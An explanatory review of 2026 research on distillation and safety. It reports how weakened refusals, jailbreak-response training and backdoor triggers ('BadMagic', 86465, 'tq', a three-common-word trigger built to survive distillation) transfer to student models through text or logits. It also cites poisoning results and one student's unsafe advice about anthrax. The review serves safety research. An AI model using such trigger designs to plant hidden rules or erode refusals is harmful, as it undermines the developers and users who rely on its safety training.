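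*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that the Meditron experiment lacks. It used two safety-trained chatbots, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and each served as both teacher and student. The teacher answered about 1,000 harmless prompts twice, once normally and once with its refusals weakened. One copy of the model trained on the normal answers and another on the weakened teacher's answers, with identical prompts and training settings.

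König and colleagues weakened the teacher's refusals using the finding that refusal in such chatbots depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They measured the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the teacher's activations while it generated text. Larger multiples removed more refusals. The table gives unsafe-response rates on 100 harmful prompts.

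| Teacher's refusals | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Weakened, multiple of 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Weakened, multiple of 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Weakened, multiple of 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The students that learned from the normal teacher kept nearly all their refusals, although they saw none in training. So fine-tuning on harmless text does not always seriously damage refusals. But this was an easy case, because each student trained on text that it might have written itself. Learning from a different teacher's text requires bigger changes to the student, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's refusals.

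The students of the weakened teachers became much less safe, even though their prompts were just as harmless. At the strongest setting, the Qwen student's rate was 54 points above that of the normally trained student. The teacher's rate had risen by 88 points, so the student acquired about 61 percent of the teacher's increase. Researchers use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait.

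The Llama student resisted moderate weakening of the teacher far better than the Qwen student. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training was more robust, though they did not test this. They also did not weaken the teacher in a random direction, which would have shown whether the effect on the students came from the loss of refusals or would follow any disturbance to the teacher's text.

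Earlier research suggests that subliminal learning may fail between models that start from different weights. Meditron was built on Llama 2 and its student on Llama 3, so subliminal learning probably explains little of the Meditron result. It is a greater concern when a company distils one version of its own model into another.

### Training on o1-mini's answers to dangerous prompts

If a student becomes unsafe because its training text contains no refusals, the obvious fix is to add some. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students almost entirely on refusals. They wanted to make small models safer in languages other than English, in which chatbots are often easier to jailbreak.

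They sent 28,190 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned the students on its answers, mostly with LoRA. The test used 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, including some languages absent from the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). In a check of 300 answers, people labelled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. On the full test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the prompts.

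Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B in their main experiment, then repeated it with three larger students. The table lists the students with the lowest initial rates first.

| Student | Unsafe before training | After all of o1-mini's answers | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 3.2% | 11.6% | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.8% | 11.6% | Not tested |
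| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.9% | 7.7% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

In the main experiment, every student's rate went up, by 16.6 points for Gemma, 2.6 for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, with average rates of 19.7 and 8.6 percent, but not the increase for Llama. Llama's four runs came out at 13.9, 11.9, 11.7 and 12.0 percent, an average of 12.4 (the paper prints 12.73), which is almost exactly where it started. Llama's answers did become less coherent. The share that GPT-4o labelled safe fell from 77.3 to 73.4 percent on average, mainly because more were invalid.

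Gemma's rate still rose to 19.8 percent when Zhang and colleagues trained all of its weights, so LoRA did not cause the decline. Lowering the learning rate did not clearly improve the result either.

Overall, training on a safer model's answers to dangerous prompts made two of the three main students less safe and left the third about as unsafe as before. None came close to the teacher's 3.1 percent.

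### Why the refusals did not help

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes, which they think reinforced one another.

The researchers tested only one of these possibilities, borderline answers. Many of o1-mini's safe answers were not ordinary refusals. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it discussed motorways and unemployment before explaining why the crimes of his regime outweighed everything else. A model acting as a judge classified 33.1 percent of the training answers as borderline and 57.2 percent as simple refusals. The remaining 9.7 percent were neither.

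A plausible mechanism is that the teacher's borderline answers train the student to start answering sensitive questions it might otherwise have refused. The teacher can steer the rest of such an answer away from harm, but a small student may be unable to. When asked about Hitler's ideas, the fine-tuned Gemma model listed them. The fine-tuned Llama model advised a man who wanted to send anthrax on how to protect himself, although o1-mini had plainly refused the same question in Korean.

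When Zhang and colleagues trained new students on the simple refusals alone, Llama's rate fell to 5.9 percent and Qwen's to 4.0 percent, both below their starting rates. Gemma's was 12.0 percent, still more than double its starting rate but well below 21.6 percent. The form of the teacher's safe answers evidently mattered a great deal.

It is less clear that the borderline answers caused the problem. The judge's instructions put answers that complied with a harmful request in the "neither" group, and the new training set seems to have left out that group too. Removing a few hundred plainly unsafe answers might have helped as much as removing the 9,341 borderline ones. The new set was also 43 percent smaller, and it was not compared with a random selection of the same size.

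Zhang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. Kim and Kim's results suggest that a student trained on thousands of simple refusals could well refuse many harmless questions too.

Their second explanation is that distillation amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses. Other researchers have found students with stronger gender bias than their teachers, and a similar process could make a student frequently give unsafe answers that its teacher gave only occasionally. This remains a conjecture here. Testing it would require removing the unsafe answers from the training set while keeping the borderline ones.

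Zhang and colleagues give the most weight to forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose old abilities while learning a narrow new task. The students' accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70 to 63 percent for Llama, from 61 to 53 percent for Gemma and from 92 to 87 percent for Qwen. The training that lowered these scores could also have weakened the effects of their earlier safety training.

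But the students trained only on simple refusals lost about as much mathematical ability, and two of them became safer, so general forgetting alone cannot explain the results. More likely, training overwrote some of each student's existing behaviour, and the new text determined whether the behaviour that replaced it was safer or less safe.

Qwen's results in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data, suggest another reason its unsafe-response rate rose. Before training, many of its answers in these languages were invalid. Afterwards, fewer were invalid and more were unsafe. The student had become better at writing in these languages but not at refusing in them, so some of the increase came from this new ability rather than from a weaker tendency to refuse.

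### How much depends on the student

The safest of Zhang and colleagues' six students deteriorated most. The three lowest initial rates, all 5 percent or less, rose by 7 to 17 points, while the other three rose by less than 3. Six models from three families are too few to establish a rule, and both Gemma models did badly, which may have more to do with how Google trains them than with their initial rates. Still, the pattern is consistent with the difference between these students and Kim and Kim's pre-trained models, which had no trained refusals to overwrite and improved a great deal with 256 examples.

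Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a developer trains a student only on answers that pass a safety filter. Let $p$ be the student's current distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of its own answers that pass the filter, $p^+$ its distribution over just those answers, and $r$ the distribution of answers in the training text. Then

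$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The left side measures how far the training text would move the student. The first term on the right is how far the student must move to stop giving unsafe answers. The second is how much further it would move because the safe answers in the training text are written differently from its own, and it is zero if the two have the same distribution.

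The unavoidable term is 3.0 for a student that passes the filter only 5 percent of the time, so much of the change is useful. It is 0.05 for a student that already passes 95 percent of the time, and nearly all of that student's change comes from imitating the teacher's wording. The second student has little to gain and can still lose existing habits. Lee and colleagues caution that this distance does not by itself determine how a student will perform.

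Their experiments show how much the choice of text can matter for the same student. They trained Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model, on two published sets of answers from larger models, both intended to be safe. On one test of harmful requests, its unsafe-response rate rose from 8 to 41 percent after training on SafeChain but fell to 6 percent after training on STAR-1. Training it instead on direct refusals without reasoning lowered the rate to 3 percent but raised over-refusal from 1 to 32 percent.

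Training on a teacher's text can thus give a student the teacher's tone and a general readiness to refuse, especially if the student had neither. It much less reliably teaches the student which requests the teacher would refuse, and even when the data includes refusals, the student may become less cautious than it was before training.

Lee and colleagues instead took the safe answers from the student itself. They put an instruction in front of each harmful prompt telling the student to refuse, kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the student on them without the instruction. For Qwen3 1.7B, this lowered the unsafe-response rate on the same test from 36 to 10 percent, while over-refusal rose only from 1 to 2 percent. Training on STAR-1 lowered the unsafe-response rate slightly further, to 8 percent, but raised over-refusal to 11 percent and did worse on two other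 tests of harmful requests. A student that cannot already recognise and refuse a dangerous request when told to would still need refusals from another source.

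## A hidden refusal rule passed through text and through logits

Distillation from logits can transfer a conditional refusal that distillation from sampled text barely transfers. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then distilled them on prompts that never contained the full trigger. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities often refused when the trigger appeared, while students trained on the teachers' text almost never did. Knowledge of a test, which the researchers included for comparison, transferred through both probabilities and text.

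The gap is large and consistent, although most results come from a single training run each. It is less clear why the two properties behaved differently, or how much a hidden trigger has in common with an ordinary refusal of a dangerous request.

### The teachers and their students

Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned some of the teachers on multiple-choice science questions. For GPQA, a graduate-level test, they used 448 questions that included all 198 in the test, so the teacher had seen the answers. For ARC-Challenge, a school-level test, they used training questions that were separate from the test.

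The other teachers had a backdoor. Each was trained on about 1,000 instructions, half of which contained a trigger and were paired with the same refusal sentence. The triggers were the invented word "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a combination of three common words, "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt. After training, the teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of prompts with their trigger and 2 to 5.5 percent of prompts without it.

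A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters taught a fresh copy of itself and a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A Gemma 4 model, which the paper calls Gemma-4B, taught a fresh copy of itself and the smaller Gemma-2B. The transfer prompts were either 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers or 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. In logit distillation, the student was trained only to match the teacher's 1,000 largest token probabilities at each position of the teacher's replies.

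The table averages the results over the four students and, for refusals, over the four triggers.

| Student's training | GPQA accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Refusals of triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25% | 72.74% | 2.19% |
| Text, number sequences | 29.42% | 75.09% | 2.12% |
| Logits, number sequences | 28.15% | 74.66% | 9.91% |
| Text, Dolly | 31.06% | 75.90% | 1.31% |
| Logits, Dolly | 31.06% | 75.24% | 31.03% |

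On GPQA, both Dolly methods raised the average by 4.81 points, or nine or ten questions per student, from a starting score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mansurov and colleagues also trained the smallest Qwen student on replies from an ordinary teacher that had not seen the test. Students of the test-trained teacher answered only three more questions correctly than students of the ordinary teacher when trained on number sequences, and ten more when trained on Dolly text.

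ARC-Challenge provides firmer evidence, at least for Qwen. Training on text from number sequences raised the smallest student's score from 50.0 to 56.3 percent when the teacher had trained on the test's practice questions, and lowered it to 47.4 percent when the teacher had not. Some of that gain may reflect skill at answering with a single letter rather than knowledge of science, because the teacher practised only single-letter answers. The Gemma students hardly changed, but their teacher had no gain to pass on, since its own score fell slightly after the extra training, from 89.4 to 88.6 percent.

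For refusals, averaging over both sets of prompts gives 20.47 percent after logit distillation and 1.72 percent after text distillation, which is slightly below the untrained models' 2.19 percent. The common-word trigger produced the largest gap with Dolly prompts:

| Student | Before training | After text | After logits | After logits, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 4.0% |
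| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 4.5% |

The last column shows that these students had not simply become reluctant to answer anything.

### Refusals that exact matching missed

Mansurov and colleagues first counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the teacher's fixed sentence word for word. By that measure, every distilled student scored 0 percent, including the one that refused 85.5 percent of the time, because the students had learned to refuse in their own words.

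Some replies were stock apologies. In others, the student claimed not to understand the question or gave the trigger itself as the reason for refusing. When "BadMagic" appeared in a request for a database query, one student refused because the word was not valid in the query language. Another declined to list the best countries to visit because 19152 looked like a mistyped year. A reviewer could easily mistake such replies for sensible caution about a garbled prompt.

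The researchers therefore used GPT-4o mini to classify whether each reply explicitly declined the request. For the teachers, which did use the fixed sentence, the refusal rates from this method were within one percentage point of those from exact matching. People who checked 50 of the classifications agreed with 98 percent of them.

The choice of measure may also explain a conflict with another experiment. When Sumit and colleagues kept the trigger out of the transfer prompts, their students refused no more often with the trigger than with other random strings, even though the training included logits. But they counted only replies that began with the exact refusal, so they could have missed paraphrases.

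Mansurov and colleagues measured the two teacher properties differently, which makes the results harder to compare. For the science tests, they checked which answer the student gave the highest probability, so a slight shift could change the result. A refusal counted only if the student wrote one, which requires a much larger shift.

Text distillation did make the fixed refusal more likely on triggered prompts. Before training, Gemma-4B gave each token of the refusal a typical probability of about 4 percent. This rose to 25 percent after distillation on Dolly text and 56 percent after distillation from logits. Even at 56 percent per token, a sentence of about 22 tokens has a probability of only around 3 in a million, so the exact wording unsurprisingly never appeared. Mansurov and colleagues did not report the same figures for the students on prompts without the trigger, so the increase after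 text distillation could be a weak form of the hidden rule or a general shift towards the teacher's phrasing.

### How a hidden rule leaves traces

Since logits transmitted the rule, it must have changed the teacher's probabilities on prompts that lacked the full trigger. If the backdoor had no effect without its trigger, the teacher's probabilities would have matched an ordinary model's on all the transfer prompts, and logits could not have transmitted the rule any better than text.

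The mathematics of the first training step makes this precise. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same model, and a small change $\Delta_T$ turns that model into the teacher. When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, its first step points along $F\Delta_T$. The matrix $F$ records how strongly each possible change to the model affects its next-token probabilities on the transfer prompts. It has no negative eigenvalues, so

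$$\Delta_T^{\top} F\, \Delta_T \ge 0$$

and the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The product is zero only if the change has no first-order effect on the transfer prompts, as with a perfectly hidden rule. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive this direction for a vector added to a model's activations. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, prove a related theorem for changes to a network's weights. Both results apply to small changes, and a fully trained teacher may have moved further than that.

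The common-word trigger makes the traces larger. Mansurov and colleagues borrowed the design from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025). De Muri and colleagues had found that backdoors with rare triggers hardly survived logit distillation, so they built the trigger from words that often appear in transfer prompts separately but rarely together.

To illustrate how the design could work with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary prompt gives a refusal odds of 1 in 10,000, and each trigger word multiplies those odds by 50. A question whose only trigger word is "many" would have a refusal probability of about 0.5 percent. If 300 transfer prompts each contained one trigger word, their sampled replies would include one or two refusals, too few for a student to learn the pattern. The logits would include the raised probability for all 300 prompts. A student that learned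 each word's effect separately from the logits would then refuse about 93 percent of prompts containing all three words, without having seen them together.

De Muri and colleagues tested the idea by removing every prompt that contained a trigger word and then gradually restoring those prompts. The more they restored, the more strongly the full trigger worked on the student. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one trigger word, because these were by far the most common.

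The results with number sequences also indicate that what the prompts have in common with the trigger affects what the student learns about it from the logits. The sequences contain no English trigger words, and after logit distillation on them, the common-word trigger had almost no effect on Gemma-4B. The model refused 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 85.5 percent after distillation on Dolly. With the numerical trigger 86465, distillation on the same sequences led to refusals 35.0 percent of the time, although no number in them had more than three digits.

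The rare triggers are harder to explain because they should not appear in ordinary questions. After logit distillation on Dolly, Gemma-4B refused 41.5 percent of prompts containing "BadMagic", 44.0 percent of those containing 86465 and 46.0 percent of those containing 19152. These similar rates suggest a broader rule, such as refusing any prompt that contains something out of place. The common-word trigger also makes a prompt ungrammatical, and many of the refusals it caused were claims not to understand. Mansurov and colleagues showed that triggered refusals passed through logits, but they did not insert other strings for comparison, so it is unclear whether the students recognised the particular trigger.

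### Broad and conditional properties

Mansurov and colleagues attribute their results to how widely a property affects the teacher. Training the teacher on a test shifts its probabilities at many positions, even in unrelated replies, so the sampled text contains traces of that training. But a conditional rule has little effect until its condition is met.

Experiments on subliminal learning support the first half of this explanation. Cloud and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write number sequences. A copy trained on those sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another experiment, the sequences came from a version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code and become broadly hostile. A student trained on them gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, and some of those answers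 called for violence.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a simple mechanism by which such preferences transfer. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt, including requests for numbers. Training on the resulting text gives the student a similar shift, which affects what it says about animals. For some animals, adding the shift directly to an untrained model did not change its preferences, and students did not pick up those preferences from text either.

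Conditional rules can sometimes pass through ordinary text, so the second half of the explanation is too strong. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained copies of the original model on number sequences that this teacher had written. After logit distillation on 90,000 sequences, the students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names or no names.

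Sampled text also transmitted the rule, but it took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as with logits. The student first answered a prompt with a woman's name in French only after about 3.4 million examples. The rate of French answers to these prompts peaked at 17.0 percent and had fallen to 8.5 percent by the end of training. The text experiment used a different teacher and different LoRA settings, so the factor of 50 does not isolate the advantage of logits. Still, the 3,000 replies that Mansurov and colleagues used may have been too few.

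An unconditional property can also fail to pass through text. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. When a student was trained on the model's probabilities for unrelated text, its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained on sampled tokens explained none, although it learned to answer in the right format of four numbers.

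The distinction between broad and conditional properties is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but transfer depends on how much a property changes the teacher's everyday replies compared with the noise from sampling. Chen and colleagues found that this noise was decisive even for a broad preference. Full probabilities recovered the teacher's hidden shift almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while sampled tokens from the same replies fell well short even with tens of thousands. A conditional rule usually changes everyday replies less, so transferring it takes either far more text or the full probabilities.

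### Shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights. If they do not, a change that gives the teacher a preference for owls may have no counterpart in the student, and imitating the teacher's numbers need not move the student towards that preference.

Their experiments fit this. Preferences passed through number sequences between copies of the same model but not between most different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with letter counting. A Qwen model trained to count letters passed much of the skill to a copy of itself through unrelated answers, raising the copy's accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers stayed at about 9 percent, although it could learn the skill when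 trained on it directly.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes shared weights as the most consistent condition for traits to transfer, but not a strict requirement, citing work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Mansurov and colleagues' smallest Qwen student also improved on ARC-Challenge after training on a larger model's number sequences. Alibaba distilled both models from larger Qwen3 models, which may have made them similar enough for the transfer to work, but with one training run the gain could also be partly luck.

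Transfer through logits depends less on shared weights when the transfer prompts contain the trigger's words. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, the smaller Gemma student still refused 56.5 percent of triggered prompts. De Muri and colleagues distilled a Llama 2 teacher into a Mistral student, a model from a different company. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained the trigger, and the student did the same on 68.6 percent of triggered prompts and 3.3 percent of others. The student could learn what each word did directly from the teacher's probabilities, without relying on a match between the two models' weights.

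König and colleagues provide the main evidence that text can transmit changes in refusal. A Qwen2.5 student trained on only harmless answers from their most weakened teacher had an unsafe-response rate of 60 percent, compared with 6 percent for a student of the normal teacher. The teacher decoded greedily, so chance sampling of rare tokens cannot explain the transfer. The result agrees with the broad-property account, because the researchers shifted the teacher's activations in the same way on every prompt, harmless or not. It also means that a developer who distils a model into a copy of itself cannot rely on sampled text to filter out damage to the teacher's refusals.

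### How firm the comparison is

Mansurov and colleagues trained most of their students with only one random seed. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the same logit experiment with three seeds, the students answered in French 15.0, 16.8 and 38.8 percent of the time, so the 85.5 percent for Gemma-4B could have been quite different with another seed. It is much more certain that students distilled from logits refuse more often than those distilled from text. Four students, four triggers and two sets of prompts make 32 matched pairs, and the logit student refused more often in 31 of them and tied in the other.

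Keeping only the top 1,000 probabilities probably did not create the gap, since truncation would normally weaken logit distillation, though not always. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a small model's preference for bears passed to its student most strongly when training used only the 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position. Removing animal names from those tokens greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that much of the preference passed through the probabilities of words that did not appear in the text. However, the student wrote the replies in that experiment, and the trait was a preference rather than a refusal.

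Text may have been at a disadvantage because Mansurov and colleagues updated all of the students' weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences passed through number sequences at some LoRA sizes but disappeared when they trained every weight. König and colleagues, who did see refusals weaken through text, used a form of LoRA. De Muri and colleagues, who used logits, got similar results with LoRA and with full training. Repeating the main comparison with LoRA might therefore narrow the gap between text and logits, although ordinary LoRA would not guarantee it. When Dubiński and colleagues applied an adapter of the same width to more of the model's layers, their French rule almost stopped passing even through logits.

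In both families in the main comparison, the teacher and student also shared a tokenizer and had similar training. A company distilling a competitor's model would seldom have either advantage, or access to the logits.

### How far a backdoor resembles a safety refusal

An ordinary safety refusal is conditional too. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent behaves normally when asked for a cooking recipe, just as a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger. If the transfer prompts are all harmless, the teacher's text will show few signs of the refusal or the backdoor. This similarity is the best reason to use backdoors as a stand-in for safety refusals. Backdoors also let researchers choose a rule that the student cannot already have, which is nearly impossible with refusals of dangerous requests because most chatbots have learned some version of them.

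But the requests covered by a safety refusal are all harmful, and the student probably already represents harm from pre-training. A student that learns to refuse help with one poison may therefore refuse help with others. It could not guess from the word "BadMagic" that it should refuse, so a backdoor is harder to pass on in this respect. A change to ordinary refusal can also affect replies to harmless prompts, as it did in the students trained from König and colleagues' weakened teachers.

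Mansurov and colleagues tested whether a student would acquire a new reason to refuse. Developers who distil one safety-trained chatbot into another more often need to know whether the student will keep the refusals it already has, which it can do without learning anything from its teacher.

The backdoor results probably apply best to narrow rules that a student would not otherwise have. Suppose a company trains its model never to discuss one court case. Text about programming and cooking would be unlikely to pass on that rule, while logits might pass on some of it if the prompts often mentioned courts, judges or the people involved. A general reluctance to help with violence is much more like the broad traits that have passed through harmless text, at least between models with the same starting weights.

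## A refusal rule whose trigger appears in the training prompts

Sampled text can transfer a hidden refusal rule if some of the transfer prompts contain the trigger, although it barely transferred the rules that Mansurov and colleagues studied. Sumit and colleagues put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts. In one of their model families, students trained on text alone came about three quarters of the way to matching students trained on text and logits.

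They also trained students with no teacher, and some of these learned the rule almost as well. So a student that refuses the same request as its teacher may have learned this from the training examples, whoever wrote them. The students' rules also often covered different prompts from their teachers'.

### Three kinds of student

Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher on 2,000 ordinary instructions. They added the trigger string "tq" to 200 of these and paired each of the 200 with the same refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." For half of the teachers, they inserted "tq" at a random point between words, and for the other half they added it to the end of the instruction.

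The experiment used three model families. The teacher and student had 3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 3 billion and 1 billion in Llama 3.2, and 4 billion and 1 billion in Gemma 3. Each family had three teachers for each trigger position.

The teachers then answered the 3,000 transfer prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained up to three kinds of student on these prompts:

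- The text-and-logits student learned from the teacher's replies and from its next-token probabilities, with equal weight on each.
- The text-only student learned from the same replies without the probabilities. Sumit and colleagues trained this kind for only two of the six combinations of family and trigger position.
- The no-teacher student learned from answers that people had written to the 2,850 ordinary prompts, and from the fixed refusal on the other 150.

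The no-teacher student shows how much of the rule a model can learn from 150 refusals alone. No student was trained on logits alone, so the experiment measures what logits add to training on text.

### Selectivity

A student that refuses whenever "tq" appears may have learned a rule about that string, or it may refuse any prompt with stray letters in it. To tell these apart, Sumit and colleagues also tested six other strings: "zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq". They defined selectivity as

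$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with "tq" in the prompt and $C_j$ is the rate with the $j$-th of the other strings. They measured each rate on 120 new instructions, with eight sampled replies to each.

The Qwen teachers trained with a randomly placed trigger refused 96 percent of prompts containing "tq" and 51 percent of prompts containing one of the other strings, for a selectivity of 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their text-and-logits students refused 16 and 19 percent of these prompts, respectively, for a selectivity of −0.03.

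Selectivity is zero for a model that never refuses and for one that always refuses. A fall in selectivity can therefore mean that the rule failed to transfer or that it became broader, and distinguishing the two requires the underlying refusal rates. Each row of the table gives the average selectivity of three teachers and the average for their students.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Text and logits | Text only | No teacher |
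|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | Not trained | −0.012 |
| Qwen, appended | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Llama, appended | 0.294 | 0.910 | Not trained | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | Not trained | 0.098 |
| Gemma, appended | 0.866 | 0.805 | Not trained | 0.771 |

### What text transferred and what logits added

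The Qwen students with an appended trigger give the clearest comparison of text and logits. Students without a teacher refused about 10 percent of prompts containing "tq", students given the teacher's text refused 62 percent, and students given both text and logits refused 95 percent. Text alone closed about 61 percent of the gap in refusals between the no-teacher and text-and-logits students, and 77 percent of the gap in selectivity.

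Adding logits made the student's refusal much stronger, but it also made the student refuse more often on wrong strings. The text-only student's figures imply that it refused about 22 percent of prompts with a wrong string, compared with 44 percent for the student that also had logits. For every 100 refusals on the trigger, "tq", the text-only student would refuse about 36 times on a wrong string and the other student about 46 times. By this ratio, the logits made the refusal less precise. Sumit and colleagues describe the logits as sharpening the backdoor, and the logits did widen the difference between refusals on the trigger and on other strings.

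The size of the logits' advantage is uncertain. Sumit and colleagues trained nine text-and-logits students in this arm, varying the teacher and the choice of triggered prompts. Selectivity ranged from 0.42 to 0.66 for these students and from 0.34 to 0.45 for the three text-only students. For one of the three teachers, the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

Text also helped in the Llama arm with a randomly placed trigger, where it closed about half of the selectivity gap between the student with no teacher and the student trained on both text and logits. The refusal rate on prompts with the trigger was 15 percent without a teacher, 27 percent with text, and 47 percent with text and logits. For all three teachers, the text-only student's selectivity was between that of the other two students.

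It is less clear that the text transferred the teacher's rule. The training data for the text-only and no-teacher students contained the same refusal on the same 150 prompts, so the difference between the students must come from the 2,850 ordinary replies. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit text from a model in its own family more easily than text written by people, which leaves it more capacity to learn from the few triggered examples. The students' average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers. These losses correspond to a typical per-token probability of 37 to 55 percent for the teachers' text and 12 to 15 percent for the human answers.

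*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) had found the same difference with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, which predicted answers from several language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, more easily than human answers to the same questions. That supports the first half of the explanation. To test the rest, Sumit and colleagues propose rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style. Another test would use ordinary replies from a Qwen model without the backdoor. If a student of that model learned the rule just as well, the backdoored teacher's ordinary text would have contributed nothing specific to the rule.

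### Students that learned the rule without a teacher

In Llama and Gemma, 150 examples were enough to teach the appended rule. The no-teacher students refused 87 to 93 percent of prompts ending in "tq", and their selectivity was only about 0.03 lower than that of students with both text and logits.

In the Llama results, the teacher's selectivity made little difference to the student's. The three teachers had selectivities of 0.09, 0.19 and 0.61, yet their students all scored 0.91. If the students had copied their teachers' rules, their selectivities should have differed too.

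With a randomly placed trigger, the teacher raised selectivity in Gemma from 0.098 to 0.537. Sumit and colleagues suggest that an appended trigger is easier to learn because it always appears in the same place, while a randomly placed one appears in 150 different contexts. Their experiment doesn't establish this, nor does it explain why the Qwen student could not learn even the appended rule by itself. That student had half as many parameters as the others, but it also came from a different model family and had different pre-training.

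The refusal rate also depended on the number of triggered prompts in training. Qwen students trained on text and logits refused 7 percent of prompts ending in "tq" with 60 triggered prompts, 95 percent with 150, and 98 percent with 300. Raising the number to 300 did not reduce refusals on the other strings.

Five percent is a large share of a training set for one trigger string, but the number of triggered prompts may matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of triggered examples worked. Sumit and colleagues kept the size of their transfer set fixed, so they could not separate the effect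 of number from that of share. If the same pattern holds in distillation, 150 triggered prompts could be enough to transfer the refusal rule in a much larger set.

### Wider and narrower rules

The next table shows how often the teachers and their text-and-logits students refused with the real trigger and with the other six strings.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, "tq" | Student, "tq" | Teacher, other strings | Student, other strings |
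|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen, appended | 99.5% | 95% | 99% | 44% |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Llama, appended | 100% | 97% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 79% | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7% | 97% | 13% | 17% |

The appended rule became much narrower in the Qwen and Llama students. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any two letters, so their students cannot have inherited a distinction between "tq" and "zx". The transfer prompts paired the refusal only with "tq", so the students never saw a direct example of a teacher refusing after "zx", in either the text or the logits. In Gemma, the randomly placed rule became broader. The students refused less often than their teachers on the trigger and almost twice as often on the other strings.

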